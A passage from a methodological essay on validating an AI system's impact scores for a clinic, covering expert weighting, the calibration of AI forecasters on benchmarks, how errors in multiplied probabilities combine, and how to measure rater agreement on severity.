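| All three steps, 0.0004 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.0001 to 0.0010 |

Only 20 patients reach the final step, so its probability is very uncertain even with a full year of complete records. The interval for all three steps combined extends to the rate predicted for A.

### Weighting experts by their record

Where records are this thin, the estimate usually rests on expert judgement. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for engineering risk studies, is a way to test the experts. As well as the questions of interest, they answer seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study of food-borne illness, for example, 48 experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the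 answer was 200).

For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The model then computes two scores:

- **Statistical accuracy** is the p-value of the hypothesis that the expert's percentiles are correct. Someone whose 90% ranges miss the truth on seven of ten seed questions gets a very low score, because correct ranges would miss that often about once in 110,000 times.
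- **Informativeness** measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, relative to a broad background distribution. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges.

An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts below a cutoff for statistical accuracy get no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead is a common mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes.

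Testing is worthwhile because fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate across 33 studies, according to Colson and Cooke in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*.

Researchers test the weights by calculating them from 80% of the seed questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of the two scores in 26 of 33 studies in Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and in 42 of 49 in the later analysis by Cooke and colleagues. The advantage comes from narrower ranges, since equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Earlier researchers who left out one seed question at a time got mixed results, though Cooke argues that their method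 is biased against performance weights.

The main objection is that seed questions may not resemble the target questions. Cross-validation shows that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. Whether it also predicts performance on the target questions usually can't be tested, because, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, the target quantities are rarely observed. A nurse who knows the booking system well might excel on seed questions about missed appointments and still misjudge how quickly an untreated illness worsens.

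Some experts do seem to be consistently better than others, at least within one study's seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels almost never showed differences in performance like those in the real ones. The clinic can also choose seed questions closer to its target, such as questions about the results of delayed-treatment trials that its experts have not read. These at least concern the effect of a delay, unlike questions about booking data.

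### How well calibrated AI forecasters are

The clinic's estimator is an AI system, and researchers have tested language models on thousands of resolvable questions. Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on the prediction market Kalshi, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. They scored models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sport. The expected calibration error was 0.042 for GPT-5, 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.069 for the market. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 was about the same as the market's 0.187. But the models were given the market price and a selection of news before answering, so some of their accuracy may come from the traders' forecasts.

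Bosse and colleagues tested models on their generated questions on subjects such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy. The models worked from research done in late October 2025, and the questions resolved by the end of December.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
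| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The better models differ from the weaker ones mainly in resolution. All of them gave probabilities that were too high on average, between 0.37 and 0.42, when only 29% of the events happened. An impact estimator with the same bias would overstate the expected number of harms by a quarter to almost a half.

Newer models show a similar pattern on short-range forecasts. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested models on prediction-market questions collected in September 2026 that closed within 14 days, with the market price hidden. On the 144 questions that could be scored, the average forecast of four models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. Claude Sonnet 5 was much worse at the low end, where events it gave a probability near 0.05 happened 38% of the time.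 The sample made such failures more likely because it excluded questions that the market priced below 10% or above 90%, so a forecast of 0.05 usually meant disagreeing with the traders. The same exclusion makes the results weak evidence about events with a probability of 0.001. Accuracy was similar in sport. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), none of four models beat the betting market's Brier score over 104 matches.

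ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It combines questions from prediction platforms with questions generated from data series such as share prices. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, has reliably beaten the market prices supplied with the questions. These comparisons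 measure overall accuracy, so a validator interested in calibration has to separate it out.

Some miscalibration is easy to correct once outcomes are known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, describes fitting a logistic curve from the stated probabilities to the outcomes of two quarters of tournament questions. Adjusting the AI forecasts with this curve improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The clinic could do the same for missed appointments, but not for illnesses that appear next year, because it has no outcomes for them.

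### Longer horizons and questions that never resolve

These AI results cover days, weeks or a few months, but the clinic needs to know about the following year. Economic forecasts cover longer periods. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) splits the errors of two well-known series into calibration and resolution at each horizon. Professional forecasts of US inflation and growth showed no sign of miscalibration, but their resolution collapsed between forecasts for the current quarter and forecasts for the next. In the Bank of England's forecasts, resolution gradually fell towards zero, and calibration often deteriorated after that. Forecasts can therefore stay calibrated at longer horizons, though sometimes only because they have become little more than base rates.

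*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests general-purpose models for forecasting time series. Models that reached later dates by feeding their own predictions back in were consistently overconfident over long horizons, and the error shrank when they predicted a longer stretch at a time. The clinic's system also builds later steps on earlier ones, so its validator should look for the same overconfidence.

For long horizons, the best evidence comes from political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored after 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. On nuclear weapons, forecasters could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones after 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*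 pairs cases where the event happened with cases where it did not, and reports that specialists had given the first a higher probability in about 97% of pairs, and generalists in 89%. These percentages measure discrimination, and forecasters can be good at discrimination or calibration without being good at both. The questions may also have been easy, since they concerned slow-moving matters where change is rare.

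So far, forecasters' short-term records do not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In 2022, a tournament on existential risk collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved and their estimates of risk by 2100, so accurate and inaccurate forecasters held a similar range of views about long-term risk. The result does not show whether the accurate forecasters will also be right about that risk.

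No study can measure calibration on questions that never resolve. The questions in these benchmarks also differ systematically from unresolvable ones, because benchmark designers choose questions that are clearly worded and will be answered soon.

The clinic can still use its own data to measure how calibration changes with the forecast horizon. It could score the system on treatment delays at two weeks, two months and six months, fitting any correction on the shortest horizon and testing it on the others. If the calibration error grows with the horizon, the clinic has no reason to trust the 0.20 probability of worsening next year. If the error stays flat, it is reasonable to extend the result to next year, and the clinic can check it when the records arrive.

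The clinic can test forecasts like the 0.10 for missed appointments under A on appointments from before the switch, but the result applies to later patients only if they would have responded to texts in the same way. There is no comparable record of whether a particular patient who missed an appointment and fell ill would have stayed well with prompt treatment. If the system passes, the clinic can claim that the system's forecasts of missed appointments and treatment delays are calibrated up to six months ahead, and should state that limit whenever it reports the result.

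## How errors in the parts combine when they are multiplied

The clinic estimates illness by multiplying three probabilities, so an error in any of them carries over into the estimate. Errors too small to matter in a single forecast can therefore change which policy the clinic chooses, even if every forecast has passed its own test.

### A shared bias

Suppose an estimator overstates each of n probabilities by the same factor b. Where the true values are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, it states bp₁, bp₂, …, bpₙ, and the product comes to

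(bp₁)(bp₂)…(bpₙ) = bⁿ × p₁p₂…pₙ.

If each step is overstated by 10%, the product is overstated by 33% after three steps and by 159% after ten. It is plausible for steps to share a bias like this. If all three of the clinic's steps shared the overestimate that Bosse and colleagues found in language models, the predicted number of illnesses would be two to three times too high.

The clinic's choice is less robust than that. Phone calls (Option B) remain the better option only while their 1.08-point gain on illness exceeds the 0.80 points of additional lost time, so the choice reverses if the illness figure is overstated by a factor of more than 1.08 / 0.80 = 1.35. The cube root of 1.35 is 1.105, so overstating each of the three health probabilities by about 11% would reverse it. The true values would then be roughly 0.090, 0.045 and 0.18 instead of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, and B's 0.04 would fall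 in proportion to 0.036. If only two of the probabilities are overstated, each must be 16% too high to reverse the choice, and if only one is, it must be 35% too high.

To rule out an error this small, the clinic needs a 95% interval that extends no further than the distance d between the stated and the true value. The number of resolved cases is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For missed appointments under text messages (Option A), p is 0.10 and d is 0.0095, which gives roughly 3,800 cases. The later steps would need a far larger clinic because few patients reach them.

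| Step | Stated | True value if 10.5% too high | Cases needed | Patients needed under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment | 0.10 | 0.090 | 3,800 appointments | 3,800 |
| Delay after a missed appointment | 0.05 | 0.045 | 8,100 missed appointments | 81,000 |
| Worsening after a delay | 0.20 | 0.181 | 1,700 delayed treatments | 340,000 |

With 10,000 patients, the clinic can check the first step this finely but not the other two.

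### Random errors

An estimator may also be too high on one step and too low on another. Such errors are easiest to follow on the log scale, where a product becomes a sum. For three factors X, Y and Z,

If a score is the product of three positive parts, X, Y and Z, then Var(ln XYZ) = Var(ln X) + Var(ln Y) + Var(ln Z) + 2 × [Cov(ln X, ln Y) + Cov(ln X, ln Z) + Cov(ln Y, ln Z)].

Suppose each of the three factors is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that one standard deviation on the log scale is ln 2 = 0.69. About two thirds of the plausible values then lie between half and twice the estimate. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the log of the product has a standard deviation of √3 × 0.69 = 1.20 and the product is uncertain by a factor of e^1.20, or about 3.3. If the errors are perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add up to 2.08, and the product is uncertain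 by a factor of 2³ = 8. The table also shows how far the mean of the product exceeds its median, assuming that the errors are normal on the log scale.

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Product uncertain by a factor of | Mean of the product ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.7 |

*Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (Braband and Schäbe, 2015) suggests a rule of thumb for smaller errors, which is to allow for about 50% more uncertainty after one addition or multiplication and about 30% more for each further one. The rule assumes independent inputs with normal or log-normal errors. In the paper's main example, the two inputs have relative standard deviations of 27% and 30%, and their product has one of 41%, about 50% more than the first input's. In an example with three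 factors, the uncertainty roughly doubles. The paper studies safety integrity levels, which are bands of tolerable failure rates that each span a factor of ten. It concludes that if the result has to fall within a band that wide, the bands for the inputs should span a factor of only about √10.

I would not apply these percentages to the clinic without checking the assumptions. If each input has a log-normal error of a factor of 2, its relative standard deviation is 79%, and the product of three such inputs has a relative standard deviation of 180%. That is an increase of about 130%, compared with about 80% under the rule. Correlated errors would make the increase larger still.

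Multiplying a longer chain of probabilities produces a larger relative error. In *Caveats on Bayesian and hidden-Markov models*, Schomaker (2016) drew 100,000 sets of random probabilities for each chain length and compared their products before and after adding random errors. At an error amplitude of 0.3, a product of ten probabilities was off by about 100% and a product of twenty by about 200%. Schomaker calls these tests rather primitive, partly because they let the erroneous values leave the range from 0 to 1. With normally distributed errors, the products were off by 50% and 80%.

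### Medians and means

The last column of the table matters because an impact score is meant to be an expected total. Suppose the true value of a factor is equally likely to be half or twice the estimate. The average true value is then 1.25 times the estimate, because doubling adds more than halving takes away. With three such independent factors, the average product is 1.25³, or about 1.95, times the product of the estimates. For log-normal errors, the mean is the median times e raised to half the log variance. Three independent factors with a log variance of 0.48 each have a combined log variance of 1.44, so the mean of their product is e^0.72, or about 2.1, times the median.

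If the clinic's three probabilities are medians with this much independent uncertainty, the expected number of illnesses is about 21 under A and 8 under B, compared with 10 and 4 in the score. The log-normal distribution is only approximate here, since the probability estimated at 0.20 would have about a 1% chance of exceeding 1. B's expected advantage grows from 0.28 to 1.42 points. But if the two missed-appointment rates are wrong by the same factor, there is a 40% chance that the illness figure is at least 1.35 times too high, which would make A the better policy. The validator should find out whether the estimator's numbers are means or medians, and report the chance of a reversal beside the expected difference.

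The factor of 2 is also an estimate. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, Taleb and Cirillo (2019) start from a normal distribution and suppose that its true standard deviation is equally likely to be above or below the estimate by a proportion ε. This multiplies the variance by 1 + ε², and each further layer of doubt about the error rate multiplies it by 1 + ε² again. If the clinic's log standard deviation of 1.20 is equally likely to be 50% higher or 50% lower, the mean of the product rises from 2.1 to 3.1 times the median.

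Using means instead of medians solves the problem only if the errors are independent. Nuclear engineers call it a state-of-knowledge correlation when several inputs rest on the same uncertain information. Guidance from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, covers it as part of computing plant risk. Suppose two identical pumps have the same unknown failure probability, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Multiplying the means gives 0.0001 for the failure of both. The right figure is the mean of the squared probability, 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, twice as high. The clinic's system could have the same error if its figures for delay and worsening both came from one unrepresentative hospital study.

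### Calibrated steps with a miscalibrated product

Dependence can also spoil a product when every step is calibrated. Suppose two events each have a true probability of 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the other half, and that the high cases are the same for both. A forecaster who can't tell the cases apart says 0.5 for each event. Both forecasts are calibrated, because each event happens half the time. Their product is 0.25, but the events happen together at a rate of

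½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The missing 0.16 is the covariance between the two true probabilities. If one event were likely exactly when the other was unlikely, the joint rate would be 0.09 and the product would be far too high. Testing the events separately would not reveal either error.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that calibration concerns each quantity separately. Even an expert whose distribution for every quantity is exactly right will make related errors on quantities that share a common cause.

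At the clinic, the common cause could be poor health. Suppose 2,000 of the patients are chronically ill. They miss more appointments than the others, and each missed appointment is more likely to delay treatment they need.

| Patients | Number | Probability of missing | Probability that missing delays needed treatment | Delayed treatments under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically ill | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 102 |
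| Others | 8,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 8 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 110 |

Averaged over all 10,000 patients, the probability of missing an appointment is 0.10 and the probability that a missed appointment would delay treatment is 0.05, exactly as the system estimates. Multiplying them predicts 50 delayed treatments, but the true number is 110. The prediction is too low because the 1,000 patients who miss an appointment are more likely than average to have their treatment delayed, at a rate of 0.11 rather than 0.05.

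The remedy is to ask for conditional probabilities: the probability of a delay among patients who miss an appointment, and the probability of worsening among those who miss one and have their treatment delayed. Höltgen (2026) gives a formal reason in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. He calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose a predictor is calibrated on "missed" and on "missed and delayed", and gives every patient the same forecast for each. Its probability of delay given a missed appointment is then calibrated among those who miss if and only if it equals the forecast for "missed and delayed" divided by the forecast for "missed". In the abstract example above, the conditional probability is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 0.41.

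The clinic should also test its prediction for the joint event whenever the outcome can be observed. By the end of May, it can count from its records how many of March's patients missed an appointment and then had their treatment delayed. If the prediction is 50 among 10,000 patients, chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 36 or more than 64, so a count of 110 would reveal the dependence. The test is much less sensitive to a small shared bias. If the estimates for both steps are 10.5% too high, the expected count is 41, which is within the range of chance.

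When nobody can count how often events occur together, setting a minimum for their estimated joint probability gives some protection against underestimating it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets one in NUREG-1855, as part of its advice on when analysts may drop an accident scenario from a risk assessment. If a scenario involves several human errors, their joint probability should not go below 1 in 100,000 unless a detailed analysis of their dependence justifies it. Three independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each would have a joint probability of 1 in a million, but one cause, such as an operator falling ill during the accident, could produce all three.

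Höltgen's paper also shows that if predictions are calibrated within each group of outcomes that matter equally, the predicted total value of all the outcomes is exactly right. An impact score would therefore have the correct total, given its severities and weights, if it predicted the right number of final harms at each level of severity. This suggests concentrating the testing on those numbers, because the forecasts of missed appointments and delays matter only for predicting them.

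### From an intermediate prediction to the harm

Many AI systems predict an intermediate state, such as a diagnosis, which a later calculation converts into a risk. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) argues that validating the classifier does not validate that risk. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a patient with chest pain a 52% probability of acid reflux, an 18% probability of muscle pain and a 30% probability of having one of three dangerous conditions. Patients with reflux have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, but the average risk across all five diagnoses, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.6%. Even if the model is right that reflux is the most likely diagnosis, using the risk for reflux alone understates the patient's risk more than fiftyfold.

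Averaging over the diagnoses avoids that error, but it is guaranteed to give the patient's own risk only if the model's probabilities are correct and the risk within each diagnosis does not depend on anything else known about the patient. Philosophers call the assumption that these within-diagnosis risks stay fixed "rigidity". Calibration does not guarantee that it holds, and Humpherys and Jones show that when it fails, the weighted average can be further from the truth than the risk for the most likely diagnosis.

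The clinic's score relies on a similar assumption, that the probability of delay after a missed appointment is 0.05 under both policies. But phone calls may change which patients miss appointments. If the calls mainly bring in healthy people who had forgotten, those who still miss under B will be sicker than those who miss under A. If the probability of delay is 0.05 under A but 0.07 under B, then B leads to 5.6 illnesses rather than 4, its advantage on illness shrinks to 0.79 points, and A becomes the better choice. Even a perfect forecast of missed appointments would not reveal this. The clinic has to compare the delay rates among patients who miss under each policy, which it can do if it keeps the records from before the switch.

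Humpherys and Jones recommend testing the final risk against real outcomes, and checking whether patient data still help predict the outcome once the state is known. They also warn that a classifier's probabilities reflect the population it was developed in. In another invented example, a breast-imaging model is developed in a population where 10% of cases belong to the more suspicious of two categories, then is used in a clinic where 40% do. Correcting for this difference raises the estimated cancer risk for the same image from 2.5% to 4.6%.

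### Paths that the chain leaves out

A chain of probabilities describes only one route to a harm. Adding steps makes that route look less likely, which can make the risk seem negligible even when other routes lead to the same harm. Ten steps at 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.11. If every step has a backup that works half the time when the step fails, the probability of each step rises to 0.9 and the joint probability rises to 0.35.

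The clinic's chain starts with a missed appointment, but treatment can also be delayed for patients who attend, perhaps because a test result is lost. Suppose, as in the earlier consistency example, that the probability of a delay after a kept appointment is 0.01, and that a delay worsens the illness with probability 0.20, the same as after a missed appointment.

| Illnesses per 10,000 patients | A | B |
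|---|---|---|
| After a missed appointment | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| After a kept appointment | 18.0 | 19.2 |
| Total | 28.0 | 23.2 |
| Score, including lost time | 5.84 | 5.78 |

The omitted path accounts for more illnesses than the one in the score. Including it reduces B's advantage from 0.28 to 0.06 points, because the 600 patients brought in by the phone calls still face a small risk of delay. Other omitted paths may exist under B alone. For example, staff who are busy phoning patients might miss incoming calls from sick ones, and two additional illnesses among 10,000 patients would be enough to reverse the original choice.

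Leaving out a path amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Taleb and Cirillo observe that uncertainty about such an estimate can only raise it, since a probability can't be negative. A validator who can't estimate the omitted paths may still be able to bound them. In the chest-pain example, suppose an insurer's system includes only the two benign diagnoses. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100% gives a risk of 0.1%. If the insurer knows that the missing diagnoses have a combined probability of 30% and carry risks between 10% and 50%, it can place the patient's risk between 3.1% and 15.1%.

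The NRC's guidance limits omissions individually and in total. An analyst may drop an accident sequence if it contributes less than 1% of the risk from its type of hazard, provided that all the dropped sequences together contribute less than 5%. Without the limit on the total, an analyst could split a serious risk into pieces small enough to ignore. At the clinic, 5% of either score is at most 0.13 points, so omissions within that limit could not reverse a margin of 0.28. A clinic with a narrower margin would need a stricter limit.

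### When errors cancel and when the ranking survives

Errors in a product sometimes cancel. Suppose the true probability of a missed appointment under A is 0.08 instead of 0.10, and the true probability of a delay is 0.0625 instead of 0.05. Their product is still 0.005, so the prediction of ten illnesses under A is correct, and a test of the joint event would pass although both estimates are wrong. But if the estimate of 0.04 for missed appointments under B is accurate, B leads to five illnesses instead of four, and its overall advantage falls from 0.28 to 0.10 points. A validator should therefore test the steps as well as the joint event, since errors that cancel under one policy may not cancel under another.

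A validator also can't count on errors to cancel when an estimator ranks many options. Schomaker simulated a search for the most probable path through a branching tree, as in handwriting recognition, where each path is a word and each step is a letter. With random errors of up to 0.01 in each probability, the score for finding the right path (an average of precision and recall) was 97% for three-letter words and 92% for nine-letter words. With errors of up to 0.08, it fell to 74% for three-letter words and 50% for nine-letter words. But the larger trees contained hundreds of thousands of competing paths, so errors should have less effect on a choice between two policies.

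A bias that multiplies every harm by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, as in the earlier example where every harm was 10% higher than predicted. A shared bias in the three health probabilities can reverse the ranking because it changes the illness terms but not lost time. Whether it does depends partly on the direction of the bias. If the true probabilities are all twice as high as stated, the true scores are 15.20 for A and 7.36 for B, so the predicted magnitudes are badly wrong but B still does less harm.

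A smaller error is enough to reverse the choice when it affects only one option. If the missed-appointment rates share an error, both must be 35% too high to reverse the choice. If B's rate is right, the choice reverses when A's is 18% too high, with a true value of 0.084 instead of 0.10. The clinic should therefore be most careful with the inputs that differ between the policies.

According to Humpherys and Jones, a decision based on an inexact risk estimate is safe if the estimate is further from the threshold than the largest possible error. The clinic can apply the same reasoning to its margin. If it can show that each health probability is at most 5% too high, and that the error is the same under both policies, B's advantage on illness is at least 1.08 / 1.05³ = 0.93 points. This exceeds the 0.80 points of lost time, so B stays ahead. If the clinic can only rule out errors above 15%,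 the advantage could be as low as 0.71 points, and the ranking is uncertain.

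## Measuring agreement on severity

The clinic's choice depends on severity as much as on the probabilities. Phone calls (Option B) prevent six illnesses, each weighted by 0.6, and add 0.80 points of lost time. If s is the severity of a worsened illness, B does less harm only when 6 × 0.6 × s is more than 0.80. The system sets s at 0.3, which is above the threshold of about 0.22.

A severity cannot be checked against an outcome, even when the event is on record, because it combines a description of what happens to someone with a judgement about how much that matters. Next year the clinic may know that a patient's illness worsened, what the symptoms were and how long they lasted, but those facts cannot confirm that 0.3 was the right severity.

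Loss of health is hard to separate from loss of wellbeing in general, as the disability weights of the Global Burden of Disease studies show. These studies compare the health lost to different diseases worldwide, and each weight rates a health state from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). For the 1996 weights, ten health experts evaluated 483 states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, estimated new weights from surveys of about 30,000 people, and the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20. They suggest that one reason is that the new surveys asked only about loss of health, whereas the old exercise had not clearly separated health from wellbeing. The definition of severity therefore has to be settled before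 anyone is asked to rate it.

Even without observed outcomes, a validator can measure inter-rater reliability, which is how much more raters agree than they would by chance, although raters who agree may still be wrong.

### Collecting the ratings

Raters need an anchored scale, which has a written definition for each level. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a World Health Organization scale with five levels of harm to a patient: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "None" means no symptoms and no treatment. "Severe" means the patient needs a life-saving or other major intervention and faces a shorter life or major lasting harm.

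The definitions should separate severity from probability. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-generated responses to invented mental-health messages. They rated the severity and likelihood of potential harm on separate scales, yet the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. An impact score multiplies severity by probability, so severity ratings like these would count probability twice. The clinic should ask how bad a worsened illness is for a patient, assuming it has happened.

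Raters should also work alone, without seeing each other's ratings or the resulting total. A rater who sees the total may adjust their answers to change it. Security analysts, for example, rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) by making eight judgements, which a formula turns into a score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, one of whom admitted picking an arbitrary answer to one of the eight questions because it forced the total down to "low".

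The sample needs enough severe cases. If the clinic drew 150 patients at random under text messages (Option A), it would expect 0.15 worsened illnesses among them, so raters would probably never see one. It should instead sort the cases by the system's own severity ratings and sample from each level. It should calculate agreement before the raters discuss anything. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) did this for 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Its two coders reached acceptable agreement on the category of harm but only moderate agreement on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

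### Three coefficients

Suppose two nurses at the clinic each sort 20 cases into minor and serious.

| | Second nurse: minor | Second nurse: serious |
|---|---|---|
| First nurse: minor | 17 | 1 |
| First nurse: serious | 1 | 1 |

They agree on 18 of 20 cases, or 90%. But each calls 90% of cases minor, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieve:

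κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The 90% agreement doesn't show that the nurses agree on only one of the three cases that either of them called serious. If half the cases had been serious and the nurses had still disagreed on two, one in each direction, kappa would have been 0.80. A validator should therefore not compare kappas from samples with different shares of severe cases. With so few serious cases, a single case can also change kappa a lot. If the nurses had disagreed about the one case they both called serious, kappa would have dropped to about −0.07.

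Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For the nurses it is 0.46. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in numerical ratings that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + remaining variance).

| Coefficient | Data it suits |
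|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered categories. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with categories, ordered levels or numbers, even if some ratings are missing |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings, such as severities from 0 to 1, where every rater rates the same cases |

Jafari and colleagues follow conventions under which an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions, and an ICC is poor below 0.40 and good from 0.60. Their psychiatrists had an ICC of 0.19 and an alpha of about zero for the severity of potential harm, despite a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Averaging the three ratings raised the ICC only to 0.41. The ratings may be less scattered than these figures suggest, because an ICC is also low when the cases differ little. Across all eight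 scales, the average deviation was 0.46 to 0.60 points on a five-point scale, depending on the type of risk.

### Why raters disagree

A low coefficient does not identify the cause of the disagreement. Raters may interpret the scale differently, assume different facts about the case, or agree on both and still differ about what matters. To find out, the clinic can ask each rater for a reason and a list of assumptions, then settle the facts and definitions and have everyone rate again.

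| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scale | Raters describe the case in the same way but apply a definition differently | Rewrite the definition, add examples and test it on new cases |
| Missing facts | Raters make different assumptions about the case | Supply the fact, or split the effect and estimate how often each version occurs |
| Different values | The same raters stay higher or lower once facts and definitions are settled | Calculate the score separately for each view |

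One of the eight questions in the CVSS study has an unclear scale. Users must decide whether a flaw affects anything beyond the security scope of the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws on which Wunder and colleagues tested this question, about 60% of users answered no and 40% yes. One user wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the documentation while rating were more accurate. Improving the documentation may therefore help, although all the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy.

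Missing facts also made severity hard to rate. In a preliminary survey, one expert could not rate the damage from a flaw because the description left unclear which data it exposed. Nurses at the clinic could similarly disagree about "worsened illness" if one imagines a hospital stay and another a change of tablets. Suppose they agree that a hospital stay has a severity of 0.5 and a change of tablets 0.1. If half of the worsened illnesses need a hospital stay, the average is 0.3, but if only 30% do, it is 0.22 and the two options are practically tied. Once the effect is split this way, the remaining question is how often each outcome occurs, which the clinic can investigate in its records.

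Having the same people rate severity twice helps separate differences in values from noise. Nine months after the CVSS survey, 59 participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity level. Depending on the flaw, between 34% and 56% of ratings changed. Stable differences in values between people would not cause the same person to change so many ratings.

The psychiatrists' disagreements were more systematic. One scale measured how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system. Of the 170 responses that one psychiatrist rated 4 on this scale, another rated 163 at 2. In interviews, the stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements come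 from different clinical values rather than measurement error, and the interviews support this. But if the scale had specified whether a reminder was necessary, the ratings would probably have agreed, because whoever wrote the definition would have settled the question of values for everyone. High agreement on a detailed scale can therefore hide a disagreement about values that the raters had no way to express.

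Averaging is the right way to handle random variation between ratings, but a poor way to handle a conflict of values. If individual ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 25 of them has a standard error of only 0.02. But suppose half of the clinic's raters put worsened illness at 0.15 and half at 0.45 because their values differ. The mean is 0.30, and B wins by 0.28 points as before. With a rating of 0.15, A wins by 0.26 points, and with 0.45, B wins by 0.82. Half of the raters therefore gave ratings that favour A, which the average does not show, and recruiting more raters would not change this. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* resolves disputes by taking the more severe rating. This is sensible for a safety warning, but in the clinic's score it would favour B whenever the dispute was about illness and A whenever it was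 about lost time.

### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers increasingly use language models to rate severity. One way to test a model is to treat it as another member of the panel. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), three or four people and a model labelled the same AI incidents, and the kappas between pairs of people were treated as the upper limit for the model's agreement with people. The paper disregards the only perfect agreement, which was between one person and the model, because that person may have seen the model's labels.

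High raw agreement between a model and people can mislead, as it did for the two nurses. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model's severity ratings of 100 counselling dialogues with the verdicts of two experts, who judged each dialogue harmful or not. Raw agreement was between 78% and 87%, which the paper calls strong, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The model flagged more than 91% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful, so part of the disagreement must come from dialogues that it flagged but the experts judged harmless.

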